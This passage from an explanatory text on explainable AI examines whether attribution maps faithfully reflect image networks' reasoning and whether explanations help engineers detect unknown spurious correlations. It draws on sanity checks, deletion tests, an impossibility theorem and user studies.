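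In practice, engineers don't have correct labels for a spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy. On four of the nine datasets its groups were too poor to use, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for, and some of the successes took extensive tuning. SpRAy had particular trouble with gender, which is spread over many features of a face, unlike a tag in a corner. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC lowered the network's accuracy on the follicle pictures from 72.5% to 68.8%. Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, are more positive and report finding artefacts and reducing their influence on four medical datasets, in vision transformers as well as older networks.

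It can also be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Delzer and Bender's validation sets contained only two pictures from each rare group, so a single picture could change a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. Overall accuracy on the same sets was no substitute because it still rewarded the shortcut. An engineer in this position needs new pictures that break the pattern, and she has to know the pattern before she can collect them.

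## Does an attribution map show what the network used?

An attribution map led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the source tag in horse pictures, and they confirmed that the tag mattered independently of the map, by erasing it. An engineer who has only the map needs another reason to trust it. Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a deep network, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. They damage the network and check whether the map changes, or delete the pixels that the map highlights and check whether the output changes.

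### Randomising the network

If someone replaces a network's weights with random numbers, a map that describes the network should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to a network trained on ImageNet photographs and to smaller ones trained on pictures of digits and clothing. They randomised one layer after another, from output to input, and compared each new map with the original.

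The maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. This method is a variant of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero whenever the backward calculation passes through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, failed in the same way. The maps from these two failed methods sharply outline the bird in the photograph and look convincing to a person, but an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

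With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between the old and new signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so even random gradients give a noisy copy of the photograph. A display that shows only the size of the scores hides the scrambled signs.

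In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, and the integrated gradients maps still showed the digit's shape clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted them as legitimate.

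Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures may have caused some of the failures. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one could both correctly highlight it. They therefore joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. On this task, Guided Backpropagation did depend on the weights, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one.

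Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One common measure of the similarity of two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is very low. A useless method would therefore get an excellent score.

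A partly randomised network also keeps some of its old behaviour. Many networks have skip connections, which carry numbers past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also have stayed partly the same. In a test that covered parts of the image with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked the methods in almost the opposite order.

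Binder and colleagues still accept randomisation as a pass-or-fail check, and this seems the right use for it. If a method's maps really don't depend on the weights, they cannot help anyone debug the network. A pass means much less, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls the check necessary but not sufficient. In *READ* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for video networks, every method's maps changed substantially under randomisation, so the check gave no reason to reject any of the methods.

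### Watermarks that the network never learned

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution maps can distinguish a watermark that a network relies on from one that is merely visible. They made three datasets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. One had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, another had it on half of each, and the last had no watermark.

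Networks trained on the first dataset learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, here the chance of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 on pictures like those in training to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark carried no information. If attribution maps show what a network has learned, they should assign much more relevance to the watermark in these networks than in the others.

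All five methods, including integrated gradients and the version of layer-wise relevance propagation behind the horse discovery, gave the watermarked area a high share of the relevance whenever a watermark was present, even in networks that had never seen one in training. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in its relevance, while its relation to the label in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge filter.

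The horse classifier's fault is still real, because interventions confirmed it. But a bright watermark on a map is a reason to try such an intervention and shouldn't count as a finding by itself. The experiment may also be somewhat unfair to the methods, because Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, which were the part of integrated gradients that responded most clearly to randomisation.

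A network can also use a feature that does not itself predict the label. Suppose a camera measures a pedestrian's brightness plus some glare, and a second sensor measures only the glare. A good network subtracts the second measurement from the first. It needs the glare measurement even though glare has nothing to do with whether anyone is there. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular methods for giving importance to suppressors, but doing so is correct when the question is what the network computed. It would be a mistake to treat every highlighted feature with no link to the label as a fault and remove it.

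### Deleting and inserting pixels

A deletion test checks a map against the network's output:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a baseline, such as black or grey.
3. Run the network and record its score.
4. Repeat until the whole picture is gone, and calculate the area under the curve of scores.

A small area means that the score fell quickly, as it should if the map found the pixels that mattered. An insertion test starts with only the baseline and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good in that test.

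Deletion tests, like occlusion, may lower the network's score only because the altered input is unlike the training data. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a network that detects security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words that two attribution methods ranked highest lowered the network's score by about 72%, while deleting 20% of the words at random lowered it by 88%. Because a larger drop counts as a better explanation in this test, random selection ranked best.

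The result also depends on the baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on an ImageNet network and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the choice of baseline. This happens even for a weighted sum, such as the braking score $f = 3p + s$ with $p = 1$ for the pedestrian and $s = 5$ for the shine. Setting each input to zero lowers the score by 3 for the pedestrian and 5 for the shine, so a map that ranks the shine first does better. Adding the same amount of noise to each input changes the score in proportion to the weights, 3 and 1, so a map that ranks the pedestrian first does better. Picard and colleagues prove that, for weighted sums in general, methods such as integrated gradients and occlusion are optimal with a zero baseline, and the plain gradient is optimal with uniform noise.

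Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. The test therefore mostly measured how quickly a method made the images resemble the training data.

Filling the gaps with realistic scenery from an image generator can make the test penalise a correct map. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, the generator would replace the snow with more snow, and the score would stay high even though the map had correctly highlighted the snow. Picard and colleagues found that existing baselines trade off removing information against keeping the image natural. They improved this trade-off by computing, for each network, a baseline image that makes the input to its last layer zero.

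The choice of baseline also affects the map. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, however the network uses it, because the pixel is identical to the baseline. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) includes a photograph of black jets in which the method marks the jets as unimportant, although they are what the network is classifying. A pedestrian in black clothes could disappear from a map in the same way.

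### Two correct answers that disagree

Even exact calculations can mislead. Suppose the braking score is $f = \max(p, s)$, where $p$ represents the pedestrian and $s$ the shine, as before. The baseline is zero, both inputs equal 1, and the car brakes if the score exceeds 0.75.

If the engineer covers only the pedestrian or only the shine, the other feature keeps the score at 1, so occlusion gives both features 0. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. In each order, the first feature raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature gets ½.

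From the zeros, an engineer could conclude that the network ignores the shine and stop investigating it. The car would then brake for no reason on an empty shiny road. Covering both features at once would have warned her, because the score falls to 0. From the halves, she could conclude that the car needs both features to brake and would hit a pedestrian on a dry road. In fact, the pedestrian alone gives a score of 1. The Shapley values would be the same for two other networks that really do have this problem:

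| Braking score, $p=s=1$ | Shapley values | Occlusion | Score with a pedestrian on a dry road |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(p,s)$ | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 | 1, brakes |
| $(p+s)/2$ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½, does not brake |
| $\min(p,s)$ | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 | 0, does not brake |

A similar situation can arise in photographs with several objects of the same kind, since one of them may be enough for the network to classify the image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) computes maps of the pixels that suffice for a classification. It attributes the maps' behaviour in such scenes to the aim of finding sufficient pixels, not to a failure to locate the objects.

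Tests of faithfulness don't resolve the disagreement, because they ask different questions too. Let an explanation name a set of features $R$. Two common tests measure

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}),$$

where $x^R$ keeps only the features in $R$ and $x^{\setminus R}$ removes them. A low value is good for sufficiency, and a high one for comprehensiveness. For the maximum, the explanation "it braked because of the pedestrian" scores 0 on both. It is perfectly faithful by one test and completely unfaithful by the other.

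Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that tests of an explanation's faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the intended use has to justify the choice of test. An engineer worried about needless braking should ask whether shine alone is enough to make the car brake, while an accident investigator may need to know whether the car would have braked without the shine.

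### The impossibility theorem

The table contains networks with identical Shapley values but different behaviour. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that such cases exist for every question about how a network's output changes when one feature moves slightly from its present value. One such question is whether slightly more shine would raise the braking score.

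The theorem covers attribution methods that have completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the network is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole network.

This also requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the question is about. Second, the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any given behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

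Now let an engineer use any rule she likes to choose between two possible behaviours, seeing only the feature's attribution score. Specificity is her rule's worst-case chance of being right when the network has one behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance when the network has the other. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½ = 1.

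Three networks with a single input, the shine $s$, show why. Network A is the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against the plain gradient. Its score rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Network B's score rises to 1.5 at $s = 1.5$ and then falls at the same rate. Network C always outputs 1. The road has $s = 2$ and the baseline has $s = 0$.

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Attribution | Gradient at 2 | Effect of slightly more shine |
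|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | score falls |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

With one input, completeness means the attribution must equal the score at 2 minus the score at 0. Networks A and B get the same attribution despite behaving differently near 2. Network C behaves exactly like A near 2 but gets a different attribution. The proof generalises this construction: it keeps the function the same near the present input and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

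The gradient gives the right answer for all three networks here, including network A, where its value of zero seemed wrong earlier. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Each method is correct for its own question. An attribution method also doesn't have to satisfy completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are often too restrictive and build attributions from very simple functions instead.

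The theorem rules out a guarantee, but integrated gradients and SHAP could still be reliable for the particular network in an engineer's car, because training might rarely produce the awkward functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tables of data and three image collections, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of them. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image results are weaker evidence about how engineers use the maps, because the experiments tested individual pixels and an engineer usually looks at a whole region.

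If pedestrians in the training data nearly always appear at crossings, one training run may produce a network that relies on the person, while another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on the painted stripes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features occur together in this way, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that analyze heart recordings, maps from networks trained with different random starting points had an average correlation of only 0.52. Averaging over many networks gives a steadier map, but it describes the group rather than the one network in the car. Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately alter attribution maps without changing the network's outputs.

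### Asking the network directly

The theorem limits what an engineer can infer from an attribution score. She can still change the input and run the network again. To find out whether the score depends on a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying $n$ random values of it within the range of interest, $\delta$. If the network truly ignores the feature, the test never raises a false alarm. If the feature can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of detecting this is

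$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the output can change. For an output change of 1%, an input change of 5% and $L = 1$, each try succeeds with a probability of 0.4, and five tries give a 92% chance of detection.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Answering the same question for ten pixels of a watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs. At the 99 milliseconds per run that Alpamayo needed on the road, this would take about 33 minutes, which is acceptable in a laboratory but useless in a moving car. Engineers can often use a simpler test. Lapuschkin and colleagues already suspected the source tag, so they could erase the whole tag at once.

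### Testing the method on the task

Defenders of attribution maps reply that engineers need a method that works for their network and their kind of fault, and that they can test for this. In one such test, He and colleagues plant a fault on purpose. They train a network further on pictures with a small added pattern, the trigger, so that it learns to give a chosen label when the trigger is present, and they save copies of the network during training. As the network learns the trigger, a faithful map should highlight more of it. In one example, the share of the trigger among the map's top 10% of pixels correlated with the network's response to the trigger at 0.979 for the input gradient and 0.607 for LIME. The test doesn't rely on half-deleted pictures, which can be unlike anything in the training data, because the network has trained on pictures with the trigger.

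In these tests, integrated gradients worked well on complex data for which deletion-type tests had made every method look inadequate. He et al. also report that the methods that did best in their tests were better at detecting spurious correlations. But a trigger is a small patch in a known place, so a method that finds it may still miss a fault spread over a whole face or road scene.

Recent comparisons support choosing a method for each kind of network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, including convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer, the newer design also used in language models. Rankings from the convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to the transformers. Attention rollout, which follows how a transformer's layers pass information between image patches, gave stable maps but located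 objects poorly. An engineer working on a VLA therefore can't simply adopt the method that worked best on convolutional networks.

Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest on most networks when the test was whether the brightest point fell inside a box around the object. Tests with more precise outlines showed that this was largely because the box test was too easy. *READ* similarly reports that a map that always highlighted the centre of the picture, whatever the video or network, still achieved substantial scores for locating hands and objects. Such tests measure whether a map is plausible, and if a network uses the background, a faithful map should fail them.

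There is some evidence that different methods highlight the same places. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that the brightest point of maps from one method, HSIC, consistently fell in high-scoring regions of maps from another, RISE, with median agreement scores of 0.889 to 0.949 across the networks. Both methods alter the image and measure how the output changes, so they could share errors caused by unnatural images. The agreement is still encouraging for an engineer who only wants to know where to try an intervention first. Experiments with users are needed to test whether people find faults more often with such maps.

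Salek and Enguehard improve on integrated gradients by replacing its straight path with one that avoids regions where the network's output changes steeply. On a standard set of photographs, masking the pixels their method ranked highest lowered the network's score more than masking the top-ranked pixels from competing methods. This result still needs support from tests that don't use masked images.

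*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes that every attribution study state its question, method and evidence, including what counts as a feature. For the braking network, the feature might be the whole reflection on the road, the question whether it can cause braking when no pedestrian is present, and the evidence a set of recordings of empty roads, each with and without the reflection. If the attribution map points to the reflection, the paired recordings can show whether it causes the braking.

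## Can explanations reveal a fault nobody suspected?

An engineer who suspects that reflections cause needless braking can test the idea with paired recordings. Her task is harder when she suspects nothing and hopes an explanation will reveal the fault. To find out how often this works, researchers plant a fault in a network and check whether explanations reveal it.

### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault. To create the first, a spurious background, they pasted every bird in the training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the shortcut, and for 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, it still answered "bird" for a sky and "dog" for a bamboo forest.

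The maps showed this fault fairly clearly. The researchers used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, to compare each map with an ideal one that had all its relevance on the background. Identical maps score 1 on this measure, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Thirteen of the 15 attribution methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. A different comparison gave all 15 methods scores of 0.78 to 0.98, but it was more lenient because it weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background.

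The other faults were harder to see:

- Wrong labels: the team swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. The map for a wrongly labelled picture looked much like the map from a network trained with the correct label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99).
- Reset weights: Guided Backpropagation and similar methods gave the same maps after the top layers had lost their training, as in the randomisation tests.
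- Unfamiliar inputs: the team gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. With integrated gradients, the maps looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing (0.69), although the rankings of the pixels were unrelated (a correlation of −0.003).

Another kind of explanation, which ranks the training pictures by their influence on the network, did better in a small trial on wrong labels. An engineer following the ranking would have had to check about 11% of the training set on average.

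Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of them with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready for sale. The maps came from input gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture) or integrated gradients. For a normal network, the median rating was 4 with input gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. The corresponding ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained on random labels.

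Testers firmly rejected the network with random labels, but mostly because they saw it name the wrong breeds. The same was true for reset weights and unfamiliar breeds. The background fault was the only one for which most testers said the map had not highlighted what they expected, and they were less sure what to do about it. The test pictures for this network had the same backgrounds as its training pictures, so its predictions probably looked fine, which is when an engineer would most need an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people who know nothing about the task might rely less on the predictions than these testers did.

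### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The researchers in those tests already knew that the background was the fault when they scored the maps. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image, and nobody has told her this.

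The team trained networks on hand X-rays (to estimate the age of the bones), knee X-rays and pictures of ten dog breeds. In each task, they added a spurious feature to the training pictures of one class. The feature was a small tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the feature, they calculated a spurious score:

$$\text{score} = P\big[\hat y(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big].$$

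Here $\hat y$ is the network's prediction, $x$ is a picture without the feature, $x + c$ is the same picture with it added, and $j$ is the class that had the feature in training. The score is the chance that adding the feature switches the prediction to $j$. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

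They then compared maps in three ways, again with SSIM:

- Known-signal detection takes a spurious network and a picture with the feature, and compares the map with an ideal one that highlights only the feature. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern takes a picture without the feature, and compares the spurious network's map with a normal network's map. A high value is bad, because the faulty network then looks normal.
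- False alarm takes a picture with the feature, and again compares the two networks' maps. A high value is bad here too, because the normal network then looks faulty.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Known signal: tag | Known signal: blur | Cause for concern: tag | Cause for concern: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
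| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Over all three tasks, the known-signal values for the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, and those for the stripes were similar. The methods could therefore find the tag when someone knew to look for it. The values for the blur ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, even though adding the blur changed the prediction more than 85% of the time. A blur has no outline, and a map that highlights the background can't show which property of the background matters.

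The false alarms are more worrying than they appear in the table. Adebayo and colleagues also took normal networks, which ignored the tag, and compared their maps of tagged pictures with the ideal map for a faulty network. For dog breeds, the input gradient scored 0.76 on these normal networks but only 0.71 on networks that relied on the tag. An engineer who judged by how clearly the tag stood out would have identified the wrong network as faulty. The other three methods scored the faulty networks higher, but by no more than 0.07. Similarly, in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, maps highlighted watermarks that the network had never learned to use.

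The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but the values are low for every method except Guided Backpropagation, which means the maps of faulty and normal networks did differ. However, maps can also differ between two normal networks trained from different starting points. An engineer with only one network has no other maps for comparison, and a slightly different map of a hand wouldn't make her think of tags.

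The team tested two other kinds of explanation. One was TCAV, the concept method of Kim and colleagues, which detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied pictures of them as concepts, though it had trouble with the blur even then. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of faulty and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the maps, but it can test only for concepts that someone thinks to supply.

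Ranking training pictures by influence had a similar weakness. An engineer may notice that the most influential training pictures are tagged, but only if she starts from a test picture that is also tagged. A standard check tests whether the most influential pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. Faulty networks did better on this check than normal ones, so it could give her false confidence.

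### Pictures without the fault

An attribution map of an untagged picture cannot show that the network relies on tags. Let $h$ be the evidence from the bones in a hand X-ray, and let $t$ measure how closely anything in the picture resembles a tag, from 0 to 1. Compare two networks:

$$f_{\text{normal}} = h, \qquad f_{\text{faulty}} = h + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(t - \tfrac12\big).$$

A complete tag adds 4 to the faulty network's score. If there is no tag, $t = 0$ and both networks output $h$. Occlusion detects no effect from the tag because there is no tag to cover. The gradient with respect to $t$ is zero because the ReLU is flat at that point. Integrated gradients also gives zero for $t$, since $t$ stays at 0 from the black image to the real one. The two networks therefore get identical maps for untagged pictures, and examining more of these pictures would not reveal the fault.

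So the engineer needs a picture that contains the feature, and she may not have one in front of her. If a share $q$ of the pictures contain it and she looks at $n$ maps chosen at random, her chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^n .$$

About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, so ten maps would have an 89% chance of including at least one. For a feature that occurs in one picture in a thousand, ten maps give a 1% chance, and an engineer would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. She would still have to notice the feature, and the map would have to explain the right output. For example, a Grad-CAM map for a class other than the one associated with the tag could leave the tag out.

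### With and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues repeated the quality-testing exercise with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious features. The table shows the median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
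|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Even without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, and the differences were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so it does not amount to rejecting the network. People who saw influential training pictures gave networks a median rating of 3 in every condition, so the pictures made them more cautious without helping them tell good networks from bad ones. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty network.

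The warning alone did not help. People who received it without an explanation rated the faulty network higher than the normal one. People seem to need to know what to look for and to have an explanation that names it. With a heatmap, they have to work out for themselves what the highlighted area means.

### A detector trained on faulty networks

In the formula above, the two networks differ only in how they treat tags. Real networks may differ in other ways too, because a network that can rely on a tag can fit its training data while learning less about bones. If so, even maps of untagged pictures might contain traces of the fault that people overlook.

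In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) looked for such traces using a classifier instead of a human tester. They worked with simple computer-drawn shapes and three artefacts: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could classify each of the remaining 30 of each kind as faulty or not from a single explanation.

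The idea comes from information theory. An ideal classifier would have an average error of $1 - D_{JS}$ bits, where $D_{JS}$ (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is 0 if faulty and normal networks produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues instead report the percentage of correct answers, which would be 50% for guessing.

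| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 79.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Influential training pictures | 88.7 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 |

The classifier was right at least 98% of the time with integrated gradients maps of the 3D shapes, even when the picture had no artefact and belonged to a class unrelated to the artefact. A person sees nothing unusual in these maps. The result corrects the 2022 study by showing that explanations can contain evidence of a fault that people fail to notice. Cardozo and colleagues also criticise that study's measures. When they tested the measures on invented heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, almost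 as high as the 1.000 for a perfect map.

But the experiment used 140 networks for the same task, each labelled as faulty or not, which an engineer in practice would not have. The faulty networks in the test set also relied on the same artefact as those in the training set. The classifier was not given the artefact, but whoever built the examples had to know what it was. An engineer who knew that could add the artefact to a few pictures and see whether the predictions change.

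### Searching for faults automatically

Some newer methods try to list possible faults without being told what to look for. This is difficult even for visible features. One early method, ACE, cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation on their own pictures, it separated the tag from its surroundings only 25% of the time, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

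*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) searches the dataset for biases instead of the network. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the internal numbers of a larger model (here CLIP) as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Because only a few can be active at once, each tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a turtle's shell or a beach. For each class, ConceptScope hides the part of the picture where a concept appears and measures how much CLIP's confidence in the class falls, then shows only that part and measures how much confidence remains. It treats concepts that matter little in this test as context. If a context concept's strength in one class is more than one standard deviation above the average, ConceptScope reports it as a bias.

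In tests with known spurious features, the software had to retrieve pictures containing the feature. Its top ten pictures were all correct on Waterbirds, a set of land and water birds on matching backgrounds, and on CelebA, as were those of two older methods. On NICO++, a harder collection of objects in various surroundings, about 73% were correct, compared with 60% to 67% for the best older method. Choi and Lim also found patterns that nobody had labelled. In ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback turtles are on beaches and 15% are under water. Necklaces often appear on mannequins, and in another collection "ice skating rink" is associated with New York City.

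A pattern in the data is only a possible fault, because a network may not have learned it. Two models were trained on the horse pictures with source tags, and only one relied on the tags. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes one patch of a picture at a time, and its experiments on ImageNet indicate that the training method strongly affects how much a network relies on spurious features, even when the design is the same. Someone also has to decide whether an association is harmful. Choi and Lim acknowledge that their software can find only concepts that CLIP represents and locates them coarsely, which makes small objects harder to find.

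Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained a second, sparse network to imitate the calculations of a vision transformer, and read from its weights which concepts feed into which others. To check that these links matter, they switched off the ten most important concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while switching off random concepts did not reduce it. A person still has to work out what each concept stands for by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly.

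### Learning from the network's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use the network's errors to decide which concepts are suspicious. Their method needs a set of pictures with correct class labels but no labels for spurious features:

1. For each class, cut the pictures that the network assigned to it into patches, and break down the network's response to them into a small number of concepts, here eight or ten.
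2. Take a picture that the network got wrong, and calculate how its internal numbers would have to change to make the answer more correct. This is a gradient step on the internal numbers, and the weights stay the same.
3. Note which concepts appear or disappear as a result.
4. Average over all the mistakes for the class.

Suppose a network recognises water birds partly by the sea. If it misses a duck standing in a wood, the duck's shape is already there, and the easiest correction is to add some sea. If it mistakes a sparrow on a beach for a water bird, the easiest correction is to remove the sea. A concept's bias score is therefore

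$$S = \tfrac12\,(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}),$$

where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of missed pictures in which the step adds the concept, minus any in which it removes it, and $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of false detections in which it removes the concept, minus any in which it adds it. If the step adds the sea to 70% of the missed water birds and removes it from 60% of the false ones, the sea scores 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag every concept above 0.55, a threshold that they chose using datasets with known faults.

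They then removed the flagged concepts from the network's activations as it ran. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. On CelebA's blond-hair task, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Methods that use labels for the spurious feature and retrain the network reach about 90% on both datasets, although on Waterbirds they started from a larger network.

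The results for coloured handwritten digits were worse. The colour matched the digit in 95% of the training pictures. The method found colour concepts, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the pictures used for the search. The method also falsely flagged one or two concepts on average in networks that had no such fault because they were trained on digits with random colours. Removing those concepts reduced worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% in one case and 75.5% in another. A higher threshold of 0.7 would have prevented these false alarms, but an engineer who doesn't know whether her network has a fault can't tell which threshold to use.

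People also have to interpret what the method finds. For land birds, the patches show dense vegetation, which is easy to recognise as background. For blond hair, they show hair, and Vitry and colleagues think the concept may represent its length and shape rather than its colour. The method needs enough mistakes to learn from and at least some pictures with the spurious feature. Both are hard to get for a network that rarely fails in ordinary tests, so Vitry and colleagues suggest testing it on deliberately difficult pictures.

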